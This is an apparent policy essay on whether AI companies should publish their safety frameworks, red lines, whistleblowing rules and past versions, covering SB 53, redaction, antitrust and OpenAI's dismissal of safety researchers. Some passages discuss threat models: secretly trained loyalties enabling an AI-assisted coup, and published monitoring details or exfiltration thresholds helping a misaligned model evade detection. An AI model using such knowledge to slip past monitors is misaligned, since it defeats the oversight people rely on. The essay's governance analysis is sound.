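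The Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and found that, by July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published fragments. Anthropic's included a promise in its safety framework to give staff an anonymous way to report possible noncompliance. xAI described its policy in answers to the institute's survey, while DeepSeek and Zhipu AI disclosed nothing.

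OpenAI published the policy only after journalists had revealed highly restrictive clauses against disparaging the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). This is some of the better evidence for publication, because the restrictions lasted while they were secret and came under pressure once people could read them.

Outsiders can also use a published document to ask about one that is missing. In a letter posted by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators pointed out that OpenAI's supplier code of conduct requires suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI itself followed these practices.

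SB 53 sets a minimum that doesn't depend on what a company chooses to publish. The act protects certain staff who report violations or serious catastrophic dangers, and requires large frontier developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

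#### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows the limits of these protections. The company fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say publicly what each researcher had done. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link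 the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

The researchers give a different account of each dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning easy to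 monitor. The letter says he checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence behind OpenAI's investigation. But the two sides also disagree about the rules themselves, and publishing the rules could help resolve that. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say internal policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". A dated copy of the rules that applied in September would show how clear they were, though not whether anyone broke them. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations so that no one has to guess.

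SB 53 probably wouldn't have helped the researchers much, because it doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. They also described their contact with outsiders as ordinary work, not as reports of a violation. The act can therefore leave employees unprotected when they talk to the people who know enough to assess a concern. A company can have legitimate reasons to control such conversations, including the security of its models, but staff can follow the rules more safely if they know what the rules are.

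OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and the effect on other staff could matter more than the merits of the case, because a published rulebook is of little use to employees who are afraid to cite it. Korbak and colleagues said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but employees who don't know why the three were fired would have good reason to be cautious.

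### What rivals and lawmakers learn

Publishing a limit can influence competitors and lawmakers, as well as the people checking whether the company keeps it. Competitors learn that a serious rival is prepared to accept the limit, and lawmakers get wording that a company has already tried. If they adopt the limit, a good idea at one company can spread to the whole industry. But they might adopt only the easy parts, or companies might learn from each other how much they can safely drop.

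The first three frameworks influenced the later ones. METR (2025) found that the policies companies published after its 2024 comparison still had the components it had identified at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. California's SB 53 later required frameworks to cover several of these components, and New York and Illinois built on that law, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

Lawmakers adopted parts of the frameworks that almost every company already had. They left out conditions for stopping development, one of the most expensive parts, which METR found in only two-thirds of the frameworks. Politics may explain this better than imitation does, since California's governor had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024.

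Ziosi and colleagues see a further benefit in publication once a law is in place. Policymakers risk locking in poor rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence while companies still choose their own methods. That is a reasonable case for a disclosure law, but a framework is mostly evidence of what a company is willing to promise. Lawmakers need test results and incident reports to find out whether a safeguard works.

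Imitation among companies seems to have spread frameworks without making them stricter. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic ranked first in the institute's index with only a C+.

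The exceptions for competitors look like another case of convergence. Anthropic had one from the start, OpenAI added one in April 2025, and Google DeepMind made rivals' risks relevant to release decisions later that year. The companies may have copied each other, or they may have reached similar positions independently because they faced the same competition and lack of regulation. Nobody has separated the two explanations, and doing so would be hard without access to internal discussions.

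Even so, keeping these rules secret would probably make things worse. Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals and OpenAI's exception for when rivals are careless both depend on their rivals' safeguards. If rivals publish nothing, Anthropic can hardly gather the evidence that would trigger its duty, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was right to use its exception.

So far, imitation has probably raised the minimum by giving more companies a framework, while the strictest promises have become weaker. Publication made both changes visible and may also have contributed to them.

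### Secret changes to whom an AI serves

A safety framework mostly deals with what a model can do, but it also matters whose instructions the model follows. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power. Anyone who tries this today needs soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems could eventually do their work. If a company's leaders had trained the systems to be loyal to them, perhaps secretly, that check would disappear.

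The risk is greater if governments and armies use the same company's models, because a hidden loyalty would spread with them. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to:

- write rules against helping with coups into their documents on model behaviour and their terms for government customers
- have auditors look for secret loyalties
- be more open about how they want their models to behave, what the models can do and how the company uses its computing power.

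Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, asked AI companies in *Time* in October 2024 to disclose the goals and values they try to train into their models and to publish their arguments for why a model is safe. They also called for whistleblower protection. The two disagree about much of AI policy, which suggests that the case for openness doesn't depend on one particular view of the danger.

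Publishing the rules makes it harder to give a model a secret loyalty. Someone could still leave the public text alone and change the training, but they would need a second, secret set of instructions and would have to hide it from everyone else who works on the model. Any colleague who noticed it could compare it with the public text and see that something was wrong. An auditor would also have a definite standard to test the model against. This protection will weaken as companies automate their research, since fewer people will need to see how a model is trained.

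There is little direct evidence, but xAI's chatbot Grok provides a small-scale example. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. xAI then started publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where readers can see changes.

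In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages. Readers found a recently added line in its public prompts that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI removed the line. Publication had exposed a questionable change within days, but xAI later attributed the posts mainly to other, outdated instructions that a software update had reactivated. A prompt is also far easier to inspect than a loyalty trained into a model.

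Anthropic's constitution contains the kind of rule Davidson and colleagues want. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's mainstream, generally available models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A small group inside a company could more easily misuse a model with few users, so companies should also publish which models their rules cover.

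### Seeing without knowing

*Seeing without knowing*, a 2018 paper by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, criticizes transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. It argues that people who call for transparency often assume that seeing a system means understanding it, and that understanding it brings the power to change it. But a company can release so much material that readers miss what matters, and people who learn about a problem they can't do anything about may become cynical. A system that keeps changing may also no longer match what its owner disclosed.

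Ananny and Crawford wrote about algorithms, but their criticism applies to all four arguments for publishing governance documents. Readers of a framework see only a description of a process that involves models, tests, managers and deadlines. They can read a rule about testing without learning whether anyone ran the test.

Members of Congress had this problem after the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security failures. Both companies responded, but on 2 September Casar told OpenAI that its reply was "insufficient" and that it had failed to release the logs the lawmakers had requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI's reply also left out the two employees' earlier warnings, which the lawmakers complained about in October.

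On the day of that complaint, OpenAI said that it had replayed the attack and that its new monitoring had flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. This is useful if true, but readers can't rerun the test. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, because the public also learns from subpoenas, leaks and the incident reports that some laws require, but it describes most readers' position well.

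Ananny and Crawford's criticism is a good reason to demand more than documents but a weaker reason to withhold them, since an inspector inside a company also needs to know which rules to check. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, for instance, combined a public text with evidence the public could not see.

If nobody outside a company could verify compliance, the argument about catching broken promises would be much weaker. Outsiders could still notice a missing report or a contradiction, but a company could break any promise about its internal conduct without being caught. Rivals might match limits that nobody followed, and lawmakers would learn only what companies were willing to write. Anyone not involved in training a model would find it hard to detect a secret loyalty in it.

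The argument about staff depends least on outside inspection. Employees can know that their team skipped a test without an inspector, and a public rule gives them something to cite in an argument with their managers. This would not work if employees were too afraid to speak, or if the people who knew about the breach were the ones who wanted it. Whistleblower protection is therefore almost as important to this argument as publication.

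### What earlier versions add

Verification is less of a problem for old versions, because outsiders can see for themselves that a company changed its wording. Anyone with both texts could find out, without inside access, that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

Lawmakers can learn more from seeing that a company dropped a promise than from reading its current rules. If several companies drop the same promise once it becomes expensive, lawmakers have some reason to doubt that voluntary promises of that kind will last. The current text may look sensible to someone who doesn't know what it replaced. The rate at which companies revise these documents without announcing it suggests that their announcements are a poor substitute for the old text.

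If a company accuses an employee of breaking a rule, or an employee accuses the company, the employee needs the version that was in force at the time. A later version may be clearer because of the dispute. Dated versions would also help researchers work out which company copied which, since a list of current frameworks doesn't show who changed first.

Past versions of a document on model behaviour could reveal a gradual shift in whom a model serves. A company might first let its own instructions override more of a user's wishes, then remove a ban on helping its executives gain power, and each edit might look minor on its own. Readers could catch the shift by comparing texts several versions apart. They would still miss a change the company made in training but not in the document.

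## The case against publication

Publication can also make governance documents worse. A company that expects outsiders to read, compare and perhaps sue over its rules may write vaguer ones, or keep a bad rule to avoid the embarrassment of changing it. Publication may also help the company's competitors, or lead it to put more work into the document than into safety. Most of these objections do not apply equally to publishing the rules, the red lines and the past versions.

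### Promising less to avoid being sued

Companies may make vaguer commitments if what they publish can be enforced. Suppose a company is willing to test every new model for four weeks. It risks little by publishing that promise if nobody can enforce it, but if a prosecutor can fine it for stopping after three weeks, its lawyers will probably suggest "appropriate testing" instead. The company might still test for four weeks, but readers could no longer hold it to that. Soon after California enacted SB 53, *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), by the law firm ZwillGen, warned developers that they might need to overhaul their published policies because misleading statements could now lead to civil liability.

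This is mainly an objection to legal force, and either legal force or publication can exist without the other. Anthropic's two frameworks help to separate the effects of publication and legal force, because both are public but California can fine the company only for breaking one of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, describes the enforceable framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them.

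One commitment became vaguer when Anthropic moved it from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to its enforceable compliance framework. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic expected its security audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling, checks on a sample of its controls and tests by renowned outside experts. Zhu compares this passage with the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes only that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

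Legal force could plausibly explain the difference, but a company writing a second document to satisfy a statute also has little reason to repeat everything in the first. And fear of a fine for breaking the framework can't easily explain Anthropic's biggest retreat, because the promise to pause that it dropped was in the voluntary policy.

xAI's change from "would" to "may" is weaker evidence than it looks. Stelling and colleagues found the change in the version of August 2025, before California's governor had signed SB 53. xAI had agreed in July to sign the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, so European rules could have played a part.

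xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December and written for SB 53, is a better test of whether the prospect of enforcement made xAI promise less. It still contains a lot of discretionary language. For example, xAI "may" publish its benchmark results and "may" give outside testers unredacted documents. But xAI kept two numerical conditions for deploying a model: a 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK benchmark, and answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Zhu counts one weakened commitment in that revision, three strengthened and five new.

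xAI did weaken 24 commitments and drop the MASK number in June 2026, after SB 53 had been in force for six months. That timing fits the objection better, but there are other explanations. The replacement passage uses terms from the EU Code, such as "systemic risk acceptance criteria", so xAI may have been adapting its text to European rules. The number had also been awkward from the start. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% a week after publishing the 50% limit, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. A company can dislike a precise public limit because everyone can see it being missed, whether or not anyone can sue.

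Microsoft is the clearest example of regulation leading a company to weaken a promise. It halved how often it reviews its framework and attributed the change to "regulatory obligations". But this looks more like a company adopting the legal minimum as its own standard than one afraid of a lawsuit.

Zhu's broader figures show no general collapse in companies' commitments. Weakenings made up 78% of material changes to existing commitments in revisions before 2026 and 72% in revisions since. Companies added 52 commitments in the six earlier revisions Zhu traced and 121 in the six later ones, though Meta alone added 57 of the 121. The figures don't show that SB 53 made frameworks firmer either, because the two groups contain different companies and xAI's SB 53 version falls in the earlier group. They also can't show what companies would have promised without the law.

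Securities law has a longer record, and the evidence from it is mixed. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies disclosed less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) studied legal changes that raised or lowered the risk of being sued, and found that companies issued more earnings forecasts when the risk was higher. Managers may disclose bad news early to avoid a worse lawsuit later. Under SB 53 a company has to publish a framework, so it can't respond by disclosing nothing, but it can make the framework vaguer.

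Privacy policies are probably closer to safety frameworks in this respect. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated broken privacy promises as deception since the late 1990s. In a 2021 study of more than a million privacy policies, Ryan Amos and colleagues found that they had doubled in length over two decades and become harder to read. Defensive drafting could explain some of that, but so could newer laws requiring more disclosure.

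There is moderate evidence that legal force makes companies' promises vaguer, but only weak evidence that it makes them promise less in total. The objection is strongest against putting red lines in an enforceable document, because an exact limit is the easiest kind to break. It is weaker against publishing general rules, and it hardly applies to keeping past versions online, since a prosecutor could demand those anyway.

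A weaker promise that someone can enforce may also be worth more than a strong one that the company can drop. Anthropic made a similar point when explaining its support for the law, under which companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", as Wu reported in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025). The EU's AI Office could test the objection further by comparing the full frameworks it receives with what those companies publish. If the confidential texts are just as vague, publication is probably not the cause.

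### Corrections that look like retreats

Companies will get some rules wrong because they are writing them for abilities that models don't have yet. METR expected developers to update their policies as they learned more about the risks. A company that can revise its framework quietly can fix a mistake as soon as it finds one. If readers can compare the old text with the new, the fix may look like a broken promise. Managers might then keep a rule that no longer helps, or avoid writing rules specific enough to need correcting.

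Some changes are hard to classify as weakenings or corrections. Before 2026, Anthropic had to assess a model comprehensively if it was four times ahead in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced this rule with a risk report every three to six months. A fixed schedule is easier to follow than a disputed measure, but a model's abilities could jump between two reports. Zhu counts the change as a weakening, and Anthropic could reasonably call it a correction. Naver replaced a similar rule, for early assessment if a model's performance had increased sixfold, with criteria based on a system's context, use and impact.

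News coverage of a revision also tends to omit the company's reasoning. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, covered Anthropic's rewrite in one sentence about the company no longer committing to delay some work unilaterally. The sentence was fair, but few of its readers probably went on to read Anthropic's 14,000 words of explanation.

Companies revised their frameworks often in 2026, which suggests that visible corrections do not harm them very much. Of the 19 revisions in Zhu's collection, ten date from the first eight months of that year and nine from the previous 27 months. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July.

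Concern about appearances may still affect how companies revise. Anthropic published no marked-up comparison for version 3.0, its most controversial change of the year, and OpenAI announced its new safeguards in separate posts, which avoided a direct comparison with its old framework. Both companies could have had practical reasons, such as the scale of Anthropic's rewrite or the time OpenAI needed to draft a new text. Counting revisions also misses corrections that a company considered but abandoned because of how they would look.

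It is reasonable for readers to assume that a revision weakens a company's commitments, since most changes to existing commitments have done so. This assumption is unfair to a company making an honest correction, but hiding the old text wouldn't help the company much. Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six in version 3.1 of its framework, and it can prove that most easily with a full comparison of the old and new text.

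This is the main objection to publishing past versions, because they make changes visible. It also has some force against publishing precise red lines, which need correcting more often than general principles do. It doesn't count against publishing the current rules. A company that removes old versions also takes a risk, because outsiders may have saved copies, and an unexplained change that they discover will look worse than one the company announced.

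### Informing competitors

Rivals can learn from a published limit when a company might hold back. If Anthropic has promised to delay a certain kind of model, a competitor with a similar one could win Anthropic's customers during the delay. The competitor could also speed up its work to be ready. A company might therefore prefer to keep its limits private, especially if it is the only one with strict limits.

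The advantage to rivals is probably small. Most thresholds are broad descriptions, and a rival would also need to know how close the company's unreleased models are to reaching them. OpenAI's rivals could read for more than a year that a Critical model would trigger a halt, but they learned that OpenAI was slowing down only when it announced this in August 2026. Test methods and security details are more sensitive, but a company can withhold those and still publish the limits.

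#### The antitrust suit

Competitors can also get into legal trouble by responding to each other's limits. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

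The evidence is mostly public. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described the competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support.

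US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs therefore have to show an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough on its own. Four executives can support the same policy without promising each other anything. But making a statement in public isn't a complete defence. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, for using an investor call to signal to its only rival how they could end a price war.

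The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). An ordinary red line therefore raises no antitrust problem even under their theory, because each company writes its own and can change it without asking anyone.

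A red line that depends on what rivals do is a harder case. Anthropic has promised to match careful rivals, delaying if necessary, and a hostile lawyer could call that a standing offer to slow down together. Anthropic could answer that it would be acting alone in response to what others had already done, and that customers benefit from safer products. This answer seems stronger than the accusation, but a cautious company might still delete the clause.

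#### What antitrust experts have said

A company doesn't need an antitrust exemption to publish its own limits. Most of the debate since September has been about whether AI companies should get one so that they can coordinate on safety, and that debate affects how safe they feel referring to each other's limits.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. Several suggested using existing procedures, such as a "business review letter", in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within current law. Another preferred direct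 regulation, arguing that the large developers had shown they would not put safety first on their own.

One expert doubted that the authorities may weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society's code of ethics had banned engineers from competing on price because, it said, cheap work could be dangerous. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Competitors had adopted that code together, unlike a framework that one company writes for itself. But the case shows that a sincere concern for safety would not necessarily make an agreement to slow down lawful.

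Other commentators disagree mainly about whether companies need new protection:

- Before the suit, Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.
- Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to get an exemption through Congress.
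- Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies.
- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

The government has been sceptical. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. General guidance may still be coming, because the two federal antitrust authorities were revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between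 competitors when the Chamber published *The Prompt* in July 2026.

The antitrust problem is therefore an argument against publishing companies' joint promises and red lines that depend on what rivals do, but not against publishing their other rules. In court, past versions could help companies by showing that each adopted a limit independently, or hurt them by giving plaintiffs a timeline of rivals changing their limits one after another.

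### Compliance on paper

A company can meet a duty to publish by producing a good document and changing little else. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance.

Adding an auditor may not be enough. Gallagher thinks an audit of Anthropic's compliance framework would probably find that the company follows it, because the framework is easy to comply with. Illinois's audits could have the same problem when they begin, since companies there will also write the documents they are audited against.

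The companies with the best documents may not be the most careful. On 16 of Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five they consider to be at the frontier. One explanation they suggest is that such companies face less pressure to do what they write, so it is easier for them to write ambitious text. They also warn that a company may strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public text.

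Google's release of an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 shows that a rule can leave unclear whether a company has followed it. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The update, released on 12 February 2026, scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first told The Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to the update, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

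Outsiders could not establish whether Google had followed its rule. But without the published rule, the release would have looked ordinary. Because the rule was public, they could ask precise questions, and Google disclosed the additional evaluations only after they asked.

#### Small developers

Writing, reviewing and updating a framework costs a small company a larger share of its budget than it costs Google. For now, SB 53's thresholds largely avoid this problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, soon after the law passed, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded its computing threshold. Anthropic cited the exemptions for smaller companies when it endorsed the bill.

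The concern could return if lawmakers lower the thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide which companies the law should cover. Business customers might also start to expect a framework from every supplier. METR's template would make a first draft cheaper, but a small developer that copies it without the staff to carry it out would comply only on paper. Old versions cost very little to keep online, so the expense is a reason to exempt small companies from writing frameworks, but not from archiving the ones they have.

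#### Unearned confidence

People may trust a company more because it has published a serious-looking policy, even if nobody has checked whether the company follows it. There is little direct evidence on how the public reacts to safety frameworks. The nearest example is that some observers believed Anthropic's old policy firmly committed it to pause, although its board could always change the text.

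The worry about false confidence counts against publishing rules without evidence of what the company did. Red lines are less of a problem, because it is harder to appear to comply with a precise limit while breaking it. Publishing past versions should reduce false confidence, since readers who see how often a company has loosened its promises have less reason to rely on the current ones.

To address compliance that exists only on paper, Gallagher proposes that someone other than the companies write the standards. In US financial reporting, an independent board of experts writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version of this for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies work out how to achieve them. Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed rules is a strength, because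 policymakers can't define the best practices for such a fast-changing technology. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't think companies should write their own either.

### Ways to keep publication and reduce its costs

#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. SB 53 includes one for good-faith statements. California's legislators added it by amendment and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025).

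Lawmakers could extend the idea to corrections, because a plaintiff in another case could present a change to a framework as an admission that the old rule was inadequate. In US courts, if a shop repairs a broken step after someone falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because allowing that would discourage repairs. A company could get the same protection for a change to its framework if it published the old and new wording with honest reasons for the change. The protection shouldn't cover breaches of the old rule while it was in force.

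A safe harbour might not do much to encourage publication. Congress gave companies one for financial forecasts in 1995, but Rogers and Van Buskirk found that companies still disclosed less after being sued.

#### Separate labels for goals and commitments

Anthropic and Karnofsky favour separating what a company commits to from what it only aims for. This separation addresses the fear of lawsuits fairly directly, because a company can publish an ambitious target without promising to reach it. It would also help readers of documents like xAI's, which mix firm numerical conditions with measures that the company "may" use.

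Companies might relabel every difficult commitment as a goal. Lawmakers could treat any such relabelling as a material change, which the company would have to publish and justify. They could also require some commitments on each topic the law covers, so that a company could not comply with a framework made up entirely of goals.

#### Notice before a change takes effect

Neither SB 53's 30-day deadline nor Anthropic's promise to publish by the effective date gives anyone time to object to a change before it applies. Gallagher identifies the lack of any barrier to weakening a commitment as one of the main gaps in current law, but does not propose a notice period.

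One model is the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires US agencies to publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Lawmakers could apply the same requirement to changes that loosen a framework, while letting companies tighten their rules immediately. Changes that do both would also have to wait, because otherwise a company could avoid the delay by adding a minor tightening to a major loosening.

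If a notice rule had also covered clarifications, OpenAI would have had to publish its narrower reading of the framework a month before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, or apply the extra safeguards in the meantime. Employees and regulators could have objected before the release instead of after it.

Competitors would also learn from the notice that an important release might be coming, and a company might sometimes need to replace a harmful rule within days. A regulator could waive the waiting period in such cases, as long as the company published the waiver along with the change.

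## What may be withheld, and who sees the rest

A company can also reduce the drawbacks of publication by cutting a document's most sensitive passages and publishing the rest. Lawmakers and companies accept roughly the same reasons for such cuts: public safety, security, trade secrets, personal privacy and legal duties such as export controls. Trade secrets are probably the easiest reason to abuse, because almost anything a company knows about its unreleased models has some commercial value.

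### The rules on redaction

SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice both limit what a company may remove. Section 3.5 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's own rules for its risk reports.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents covered | Frameworks and the reports that accompany new models | Public summaries of frameworks and model reports | Risk reports |
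| Accepted reasons | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with the law | Keeping safety and security measures effective; sensitive commercial information | Legal duties, intellectual property, public safety, privacy and other reasons that the policy does not list |
| What the company must tell readers | The character of a redaction and its justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Nothing | That each redaction exists; Anthropic "aims" to add a brief justification |
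| Who has the full text | The company, which must keep the missing passages for five years | The AI Office, for frameworks | The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees |

SB 53 allows only redactions that are necessary for one of the listed purposes, so a company can't lawfully cut a passage just because it is embarrassing. Anthropic leaves itself more room to redact by introducing its list with the words "include but are not limited to". But it promises to note every redaction in the public version, whereas a company under SB 53 could argue that even mentioning a redaction would reveal too much. The promise dates from July 2026 and doesn't cover Anthropic's safety roadmap, which it also publishes in redacted form.

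Under the EU Code, readers get only a summary, so they can't tell whether a missing passage was removed deliberately or cut for length. The Code relies on the AI Office to notice if a company leaves out something important.

SB 53 requires companies to keep the passages they redact, and California's attorney general could use them years later to check whether a redaction was justified. Oddly, the law does not require companies to keep old versions of the documents they published.

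Disclosing redactions can take little work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A company could put a similar sentence at the top of its framework.

### Which contents could need secrecy

Companies have little reason to hide who makes decisions. Readers need to know which officer or committee can approve a release, and a thief or competitor gains almost nothing from knowing it. A red line that omits this information lacks one of its five parts. A company might leave out junior employees' names to protect them from harassment, but it can still give their job titles. Publishing an old version that names a former committee does no harm.

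Thresholds rarely need secrecy either, since most describe a result and not a method. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and nobody could build a weapon from that description. But a threshold that lists the steps attackers find hardest could stay dangerous for years, even after the company replaces it. Anthropic publishes a general threshold for novel weapons and plans to identify the most worrying pathways and share its recommendations with policymakers. A company can therefore usually publish the threshold and withhold the list of steps.

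Whether to withhold partners' names is harder to decide. A government agency may require secrecy, and a laboratory that tests for biological weapons may not want the attention. But readers can't judge whether an outside tester is independent if they don't know who it is, and when a red line depends on that tester's verdict, they also can't tell who is judging the company. Names in old versions are usually less sensitive, unless the partner is still doing secret work.

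A company can normally publish a model's test score and say whether the model met a threshold, but it may withhold the test questions and the prompts that produced dangerous answers, because these could help an attacker. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. Rivals can learn from an unreleased model's scores how far ahead the company is, but that reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the model is on sale.

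Companies have the strongest case for withholding the details of their security controls. Publishing which systems a company monitors would help anyone trying to steal a model. It could also help a misaligned model avoid detection, since models can read what their developers publish. A company can still say which attackers its protections are meant to stop, as Anthropic did for ASL-3.

A red line about security could contain a secret. Suppose a company promises to shut down any AI agent that sends more than a certain amount of data out of a test environment. If the company published the exact amount, an attacker would know how much data they could take without triggering the shutdown. The company could still publish the promise and give the number only to a reviewer.

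Hiding old versions is harder to justify. If the company once published the text, removing it mainly inconveniences honest readers, because anyone hostile could have saved a copy. If the company redacted the text from the start, the reasons for doing so usually weaken as the company replaces its security systems and releases better models. Details of weapons and unfixed flaws are exceptions. Companies could set a date for reconsidering each redaction, but SB 53, the EU Code and Anthropic's policy don't require one.

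### Who sees what at Anthropic

Almost everything a company has good reason to hide is evidence about its models and defences, so the more difficult choices concern risk reports and not frameworks. A company can show different versions of a report to different readers. Anthropic's policy sets out these tiers in unusual detail:

| Reader | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The redacted report, with each redaction disclosed | Criticise it or complain to a regulator |
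| Staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted report | Report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish |
| At least 200 employees | The full report | The same, and object if the public version hides too much |
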